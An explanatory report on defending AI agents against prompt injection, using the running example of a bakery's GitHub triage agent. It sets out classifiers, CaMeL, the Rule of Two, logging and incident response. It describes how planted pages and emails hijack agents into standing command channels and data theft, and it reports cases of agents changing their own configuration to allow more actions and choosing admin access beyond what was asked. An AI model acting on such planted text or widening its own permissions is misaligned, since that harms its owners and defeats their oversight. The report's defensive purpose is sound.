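Claude Code's auto mode does both, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. When Claude fetches a page or file, one check scans it for hijacking attempts and adds a warning to Claude's context if it finds any. Before each tool call, another check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude can then try something safer or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

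The second check covers the destination of a Git upload. Sending the bakery's code to its private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one is a leak. A domain filter can't distinguish between these uploads. Auto mode is also meant never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks.

Added safeguards have greatly reduced successful attacks in some tests. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome agent, an automated attacker that combined known techniques succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 8.0 per cent of attempts. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a later browser test succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no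 successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In Codex's equivalent mode, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, this result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. Without auto mode, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09 per cent, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode.

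Attackers who try to get past the classifier succeed more often. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12 per cent of them. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the rate fell to 7 per cent. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened version caught about half of those previously missed. Later in August 2026, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80 per cent of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

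### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and designs the software so that a fooled model can't choose the agent's actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose the baker asks a CaMeL agent to label the newest issue and email the bakery a one-line summary.

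1. A planning model receives the baker's request but not the issue. It writes a short program that fetches the issue, gets a label and a summary, applies the label and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. To get the label and the summary, the interpreter gives the issue to a second model that has no tools. The planning model never sees this model's answer.
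4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from. The summary came from a stranger's issue, and the email address came from the baker.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a policy. It allows an email to the baker's address and refuses one to an address taken from the issue.

If the prankster posts an issue asking the agent to check a page every morning, the second model may be fooled, but it can only return a wrong label or summary. The program has no code to save a note or visit the page, so the standing channel never starts.

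*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox that permits email. The sandbox would let an injected instruction send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where the data came from. A company can also add CaMeL without retraining the model. Microsoft's related system, FIDES, uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

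CaMeL still lets a stranger influence the data, so a false summary could mislead the baker or a false label could start another agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises writing the plans in Python, even in restricted form, because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

The bigger difficulty is that, for many jobs, an agent can't plan its steps before reading the data involved. When a coding agent's test fails, the next step depends on the error message, which a stranger may have written. If that message determines the next command, the agent loses much of CaMeL's protection.

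Simpler designs also separate the part that reads from the part that acts, but less strictly. Embrace The Red warns that a helper agent may read a malicious email and pass the attack to the main agent in its summary. Some designs fix the plan in advance, but Brodt and colleagues note that attackers have got round these by planting text that takes effect in a later exchange.

### The three risk conditions and the Rule of Two

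If the baker doesn't want to build anything like CaMeL, a simpler approach is to make sure that no agent has a dangerous combination of abilities.

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

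Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

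Meta's version covers damage as well as theft. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can change the bakery's live website might have no private data, so it wouldn't meet all of Willison's conditions. It still has all three properties in Meta's rule, because the live website is a sensitive system.

The table applies the Rule of Two to four versions of the triage agent.

| Triage agent | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or outside messages | Can it run unsupervised? |
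|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels public issues and has no secrets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also reads private repositories and posts replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads private repositories and drafts replies, which the baker posts | Yes | Yes | Only after approval | Yes, up to the draft |
| Reads private repositories and replies only to issues from bakery staff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Willison's conditions give the same result here. Levi attacked the second version in GitLost. The last version is safe from strangers, but it can sort their issues only if a member of staff pastes in their text, which makes it unsafe.

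The "no secrets" condition makes the first version harder to build than it looks. Guan's targets were also supposed to do small jobs on GitHub, and the agents could reach their credentials.

### Fewer tools and weaker tokens

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its job requires. To label an issue, the triage agent's model needs its text and a list of permitted labels, but not a shell, a browser or the rest of the repository.

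The baker could have the model return one word. An ordinary program would check that the word is on the list and then apply the label. The program would hold the GitHub token and the API key used to bill for the model, and the model would never receive the token. An attacker who completely controlled the model could then only choose the wrong label.

This small program is necessary because GitHub's permissions are broader than the job requires. A token that can label issues can usually comment on them too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent is allowed to take.

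Agents can also choose too much access even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch.

A coding agent needs more access than a triage agent, so its owner has to limit what an attacker could do with its credentials. Willison recommends giving it only keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. Rehberger runs OpenClaw on a separate machine, without administrator rights and with its own email accounts. If hijacked, the agent could still send emails, but not from his address.

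### Human approval

Meta's rule relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, and many coding agents ask before they run a command. Anthropic tested how well people review these requests with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

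The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was making a case for its own product. But Anthropic's figures from ordinary use also suggest that people stop reading permission prompts. Users approve 97 per cent of the prompts in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

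Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them, perhaps because plans appear less often than commands and are easier to understand. Many rejections presumably have nothing to do with security, but they show that people read some requests. It therefore makes more sense to ask the baker to approve a public reply that draws on a private file, with the complete reply on the screen, than to ask about every label.

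### Stopping instructions from lasting

Even if all these controls fail once, the attacker doesn't gain a lasting channel as long as the planted instructions don't persist after the session. The Rule of Two doesn't prevent them from persisting, because it applies to one session at a time.

Notes that an agent writes after reading untrusted text have to count as untrusted too. Suppose the first triage agent in the table keeps notes. It has no secrets, so it satisfies the rule, but a planted issue gets it to save the line about visiting the prankster's page. The next day the baker gives the same notes to an agent that handles private orders and reads nothing from strangers. That agent also seems to satisfy the rule, but the prankster's line is now in its context.

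#### Confirmation before saving a memory

If ChatGPT had needed the user's approval to save the standing rule in the 2024 attack, as Rehberger recommended, the user could have rejected the rule before the first check-in.

The program should display the exact text of a new memory and where it came from, because an attacker may also be able to influence a description written by the model. Some users will approve anything, but new memories are rarer than shell commands, so people have less reason to approve them automatically.

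#### Protected instruction and schedule files

Rehberger's attack on OpenClaw worked because the agent could edit its own heartbeat file. If only the owner could change that file, a malicious email might still hijack one session, but the agent would return to the owner's list half an hour later. NanoClaw's scheduled tasks would need the same protection, and so would a coding assistant's rules file in the repository.

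The agent's settings also need protection, because an approval requirement is of little use if the agent can turn it off. Willison's summary of Rehberger's August 2025 findings includes attacks in which GitHub Copilot and another coding agent, Amp, changed their own configuration to allow more actions.

Protected files are less convenient because an assistant can no longer add a reminder or change its procedures by itself, though it could propose the change for the owner to make. Rehberger also advises owners who want to save money to run heartbeats less often instead of switching them to a cheaper model.

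#### No automatic tool use after reading untrusted text

Rehberger also recommended that OpenAI stop automatic tool calls once untrusted text had entered the conversation. In the ChatGPT attack, saving the memory was a tool call, so ChatGPT would have needed the user's permission to do it after reading the first issue. If the memory had been saved anyway, ChatGPT could still have fetched a later issue, but it would then have had to ask before changing another memory or drawing the picture.

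At the bakery, the agent could read Tuesday's page but couldn't switch the website to Welsh without asking. Similarly, OpenClaw could fetch an instruction during a heartbeat but couldn't open the owner's inbox to carry it out.

This suits a chatbot better than a coding agent, which constantly reads outside text and would soon ask about everything. Meta describes a less disruptive arrangement, in which an agent does its research on the internet and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The agent must not regain that ability afterwards, because text planted in the pages it read could make it send out private data from those systems.

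### Better models or firmer limits

Everyone in this debate wants both. They disagree about how much an owner can relax the limits as models improve.

The case for relying on models has become much stronger. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Better models also protect people who turn off other safeguards. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either skipped permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

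But an attacker doesn't need to succeed often. If a page reached 10,000 agents and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of obeying, about twenty would obey. Attackers also adapt, and several defences that did well against fixed attacks have done worse against attacks designed to beat them. Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests therefore create a false sense of security. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

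The improvement is also uneven, with Gray Swan's results ranging from 2.3 to 94.3 per cent. Owners can choose the model for a triage agent by price, so a good result for the best model is not evidence about an agent that runs a weak one.

Willison is the best-known advocate of firm limits. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He considers even 99 per cent a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 per cent. He also notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft attacks he had collected, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

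Limits on an agent can also have gaps. Claude's chat product restricted which web addresses it could open, but in July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got around the restriction to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception that had made this possible. After such a fix, the rule blocks the same route however the attacker words the request, which a model's success rate can't guarantee. But there is much less test data on strict designs such as CaMeL in everyday use than on models, so their drawbacks for users are harder to judge.

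Firm limits are clearly the better choice for the triage agent, because the baker can list every permitted action in advance and the agent loses almost no usefulness. A coding agent has to run commands that nobody could list beforehand, so its owner depends more on the model and should keep valuable credentials away from the agent.

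## Monitoring, takedown and response

When the limits on an agent fail, its owner has to notice. The bakery's agent leaves several traces. It visits a page unrelated to its work, its notes contain a line the baker didn't write, and it changes the website's greeting without being asked. Each could have an innocent explanation, so an investigator usually has to combine several records.

### What each log shows

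A tool log records each action the agent takes and its result. A prompt log records the text the model receives and its reply. GitHub keeps its own records of changes, comments and automated jobs.

| Log | What it shows at the bakery | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A connection to github.com each morning | The page and its text, unless the bakery decrypts the traffic |
| Tool | The address of the greetings page, then an edit to the website | Why the agent made the edit |
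| Prompt | The baker's request, the line from the notes and the text of the page | What programs did after the agent started them |
| Platform | The change to the website's code and the account that made it | Whether the baker wanted the change |

Regular timing, the classic sign of malware checking in for commands, may not distinguish it from a developer's agent. Sophos describes malware that searches commit messages on GitHub for commands every hour, but a developer's agent may well check GitHub for new issues just as often, and an ordinary network log shows the same domain for both.

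Hijacked agents don't always check in at regular intervals that monitoring could detect. In the 2024 demonstration, ChatGPT checked in when the user started a conversation. Its requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's own network had no record of them. Embrace The Red expects that hijacked agents won't need to check in often.

Cardiet (2026), in *Prompt Control*, points out that a hijacked agent uses valid access and approved services, so security alarms may not go off. In one demonstration she describes, a user asked an agent to summarise a document and got a normal summary in Slack, while the agent sent sensitive data to the attacker through Telegram. Reading the agent's answers would not have exposed the attack. She recommends comparing behaviour across many systems over time, which is what her employer, Vectra AI, sells.

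A tool log is more useful because it can give the full address of each page. Even the full address may not prove that someone is misusing the agent, since agents on innocent projects also read a page of guidelines every day. The best evidence is that the agent's behaviour changes when the page does. If the baker's request was the same on Monday and Tuesday, but the website switched from French to Welsh after the prankster's edit, the edit probably caused the switch. The investigator needs the text the agent received at the time, because the prankster may have edited the page again.

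Platform logs can reveal an action that nobody requested. When Hackerbot-Claw attacked the Trivy project in early 2026, the build log showed that a setup step ran for more than five minutes instead of a few seconds, according to InfoQ (2026). Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used a stolen token to change the project. The attack targeted an ordinary automated job, but a hijacked agent in GitHub Actions could leave a similar trace, and defenders may have as little time to act on it.

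According to Datadog Security Labs, GitHub's logs record the account behind a request and the type of token, but not the location for events on external resources. If a thief uses an agent's token from another country, investigators can't tell the thief from the agent by the account name alone.

Agents sometimes point out suspicious instructions. Cardiet warns that most agents aren't trained or set up to treat this as a security event, so the warning may sit unread in a log. An owner could set up an alert for such messages.

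### Checking the agent's files

Embrace The Red also recommends integrity monitoring, which detects unexpected changes to an agent's files. A simple version stores a hash of each file and raises an alarm when the file no longer matches it. This would have flagged the heartbeat file that Rehberger altered and the procedures file that AgentWorm changed. It would also catch another method that InfoQ attributes to Hackerbot-Claw, which was to replace a project's CLAUDE.md, the rules file that Claude Code reads, with text meant to manipulate the agent.

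This works best for files that seldom change. An agent's memory is supposed to change, so an alarm for every new entry would soon be a nuisance. Recording where each entry came from is more useful, because the owner can then find everything the agent saved after reading a particular page. Scheduled tasks are usually few enough for a person to read the whole list.

The checking program has to run where the agent can't change it or its stored hashes. Those hashes must be taken before an attack, because a hash taken afterward would make the planted line look normal. A company can only check agents it knows about, which is why Rehberger advises keeping an inventory of who runs which agents.

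### Prompt logs and privacy

Rehberger considers prompt monitoring important because without it, companies will find it extremely difficult to work out why an agent did something. But besides attacks, the bakery's prompt log would contain customers' orders, any emails the agent read, and perhaps the flour password. A thief would have another place to look for this information, and the baker could read whatever an employee had asked the assistant in confidence.

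The log also contains the attacker's instructions, so if the baker asks another AI agent to search it for signs of trouble, that agent will read them too. That agent shouldn't have tools that could do damage.

Full logging poses little privacy risk for an agent that sorts public issues and has no access to secrets, because the logs would mostly contain text that strangers posted publicly. It is harder to justify for a personal assistant that reads private correspondence. One compromise is to keep a record of the assistant's actions for months, with a hash of each page it fetched, and to keep the full prompts for only a few weeks, in a store that few people can open. The hashes would show when a page changed, but not what instructions it contained.

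An attacker can leave the page harmless for weeks before using it. If the retention period is short, the owner may by then have deleted the record of how the line got into the notes. I think full prompt logs are worth keeping longer for agents that can change important systems, because the damage could be large and people have less reason to expect privacy there. For personal assistants, the record of actions is the better default.

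### What GitHub can remove

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit using the site as attack infrastructure and give managing command-and-control servers as an example. GitHub can remove the content and suspend or close the account, and the owner can appeal.

This rule covers attacks that cause "technical harms", which GitHub defines as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. An unwanted Welsh greeting is unlikely to qualify. It is unclear whether "data loss" includes copying a password that its owner still has. However, another rule bans using GitHub's servers to disrupt a service or gain unauthorised access to data, and that would cover most serious uses of hosted instructions.

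GitHub allows security research, including exploits that others could misuse. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access to such content, usually by requiring visitors to log in. A login requirement would block an agent without an account, but might not block one with a GitHub token.

Someone reporting hosted instructions has to explain more than someone reporting malware. A GitHub employee who opens the prankster's page will find a greeting in Welsh, so the report needs to include the line from the agent's notes and show how the agent's behaviour followed the page.

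#### How quickly GitHub acts

The fastest documented response came in June 2026, when the Miasma worm got into Microsoft repositories and GitHub disabled 73 of them. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* cites the research group OpenSourceMalware as saying that GitHub contained the attack within 105 seconds. According to HaystackID, the worm had compromised one of the affected projects before, and nobody has publicly established whether these repositories carried the code that Miasma uses to target AI coding tools. Microsoft owns GitHub, so people outside the company shouldn't expect the same speed.

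In *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub*, a developer describes reporting two repositories that copied real projects and added a link to malware. GitHub removed them about six weeks later. The developer then wrote a script to search for the same pattern, found 10,000 repositories, and published the list. GitHub started deleting those within hours.

A second run of the script found more repositories, which the developer added to the article. They were still online a month later, according to the follow-up post, *What does GitHub’s security team even do?*. The developer doesn't describe testing every file, so the 10,000 may include some mistakes, and outsiders can't see what GitHub was doing internally. But the campaign survived, and the developer links it to FakeGit, which was still active in October.

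GitHub's automatic detection removes many malicious repositories without waiting for reports. In 2024, Dark Reading's *Millions of Malicious Repositories Flood GitHub* reported that GitHub removed most of the copied repositories in a mass campaign within hours. The security company Apiiro estimated that 1 per cent survived, which still left thousands.

Planted instructions for agents can stay up much longer. The oldest intact attack in Nakibly and Babo's census had been online for more than eleven months when they checked in November 2026. Two attacks in OpenAI's Codex repository had been there for seven months. The researchers don't say whether anyone had reported the attacks to GitHub, so these cases aren't evidence that GitHub refused to act.

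#### Attackers who come back

In spring 2026, one attacker used six accounts in less than four weeks to send malicious pull requests to projects with badly configured automated jobs. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces the campaign, known as prt-scan, to 11 March, three weeks before anyone reported it publicly. The second account started eleven hours after the first one's last pull request. The attacker sent the sixth account's first malicious pull request two minutes after creating the account, and sent more than 475 from it over the next 26 hours.

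Wiz doesn't explain why each account stopped, so the attacker may have abandoned some of them before GitHub noticed. SafeDep's *prt-scan* found early pull requests under the name "ghost", which GitHub displays for any deleted account, regardless of who deleted it. The attacker used the same titles and naming pattern throughout, which let researchers connect the accounts. A defender who had blocked that pattern would have stopped all six, at least until the attacker changed it.

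Blocking new accounts would help less against attackers who keep old ones in reserve. Datadog Security Labs describes networks of accounts that were created two to five years ago, left dormant, and then used to collect information about organisations on GitHub.

### What remains when the page is gone

Removing the prankster's page cuts off every agent that relies on it, and GitHub can do this without knowing who the victims are. But the line stays in the bakery's notes, so a new page at the same address would start the orders again. The malware that Sophos describes checks each order against a built-in cryptographic key, so only its operators can command it. The bakery's agent makes no such check and would obey whoever controlled the address.

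Restarting the agent doesn't help either. In cases Cardiet reports, the attacker's influence ended only when someone cleaned the text the agent kept loading.

*Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) measured a similar gap with conventional malware, in malicious modules (packages of reusable code) for the Go programming language. Go developers usually download modules through a public Google server that keeps its own copies. By June 2025, 74 repositories in one part of the study had disappeared from GitHub, but in July Google's server still supplied the malicious modules from all of them. After the researchers reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 repositories that were still online, and Google's Go team separately dealt with 1,377 module versions.

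A takedown can also help defenders find other victims. An agent that keeps requesting the removed page leaves repeated errors in its tool log. A company that learns the page's address can search all its agents' logs for it.

### The order of response

Suppose the baker notices the Welsh greeting on Tuesday and finds the line in the notes. The order of the next steps matters because some destroy evidence that others need.

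1. Stop the agent, including whatever starts it. Closing the current session is not enough if a heartbeat, a scheduled task or a GitHub Actions job will start another one. Embrace The Red advises setting up a kill switch in advance. If the agent had access to valuable credentials, cancel them now, since the Trivy attacker needed only nineteen minutes to use a stolen one.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the logs, notes, schedules and settings before changing them, and do it before a cloud provider deletes a temporary machine. Save the raw text and history of the GitHub page as well, using something other than the hijacked agent. Git's history isn't a safe archive, because the page's owner can rewrite it. In the campaign with 10,000 repositories, the attackers repeatedly deleted their latest commit and uploaded it again.
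3. Remove everything that was planted. Check the memories, rules files, schedules and settings, along with any notes shared with other agents. Restoring a copy from before the attack is safer than deleting the one line the baker happened to find. The original README or email also has to go, or the agent may read it and save the line again.
4. Give the agent new credentials. This comes after the cleaning because a planted instruction could steal the new ones too. The replacements should cover everything the agent could reach, including credentials that don't appear in any log.
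5. Review what the agent wrote. The bakery has to check every code change, comment and installed package since the line first appeared, and look for ordinary malware. Stolen data may still be on public view. Wiz found that the prt-scan attacker put credentials in pull request comments, which stay up even if someone deletes the job's log.
6. Report the page to GitHub, with the saved copy, the times of the agent's visits and an explanation of how the text controlled it. Only GitHub can check its server logs for other visitors.

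If the page seems to be controlling other people's agents, the baker can report it to GitHub as soon as they have saved a copy of the page and the relevant log entries. They can clean up the bakery's own agent while GitHub investigates.
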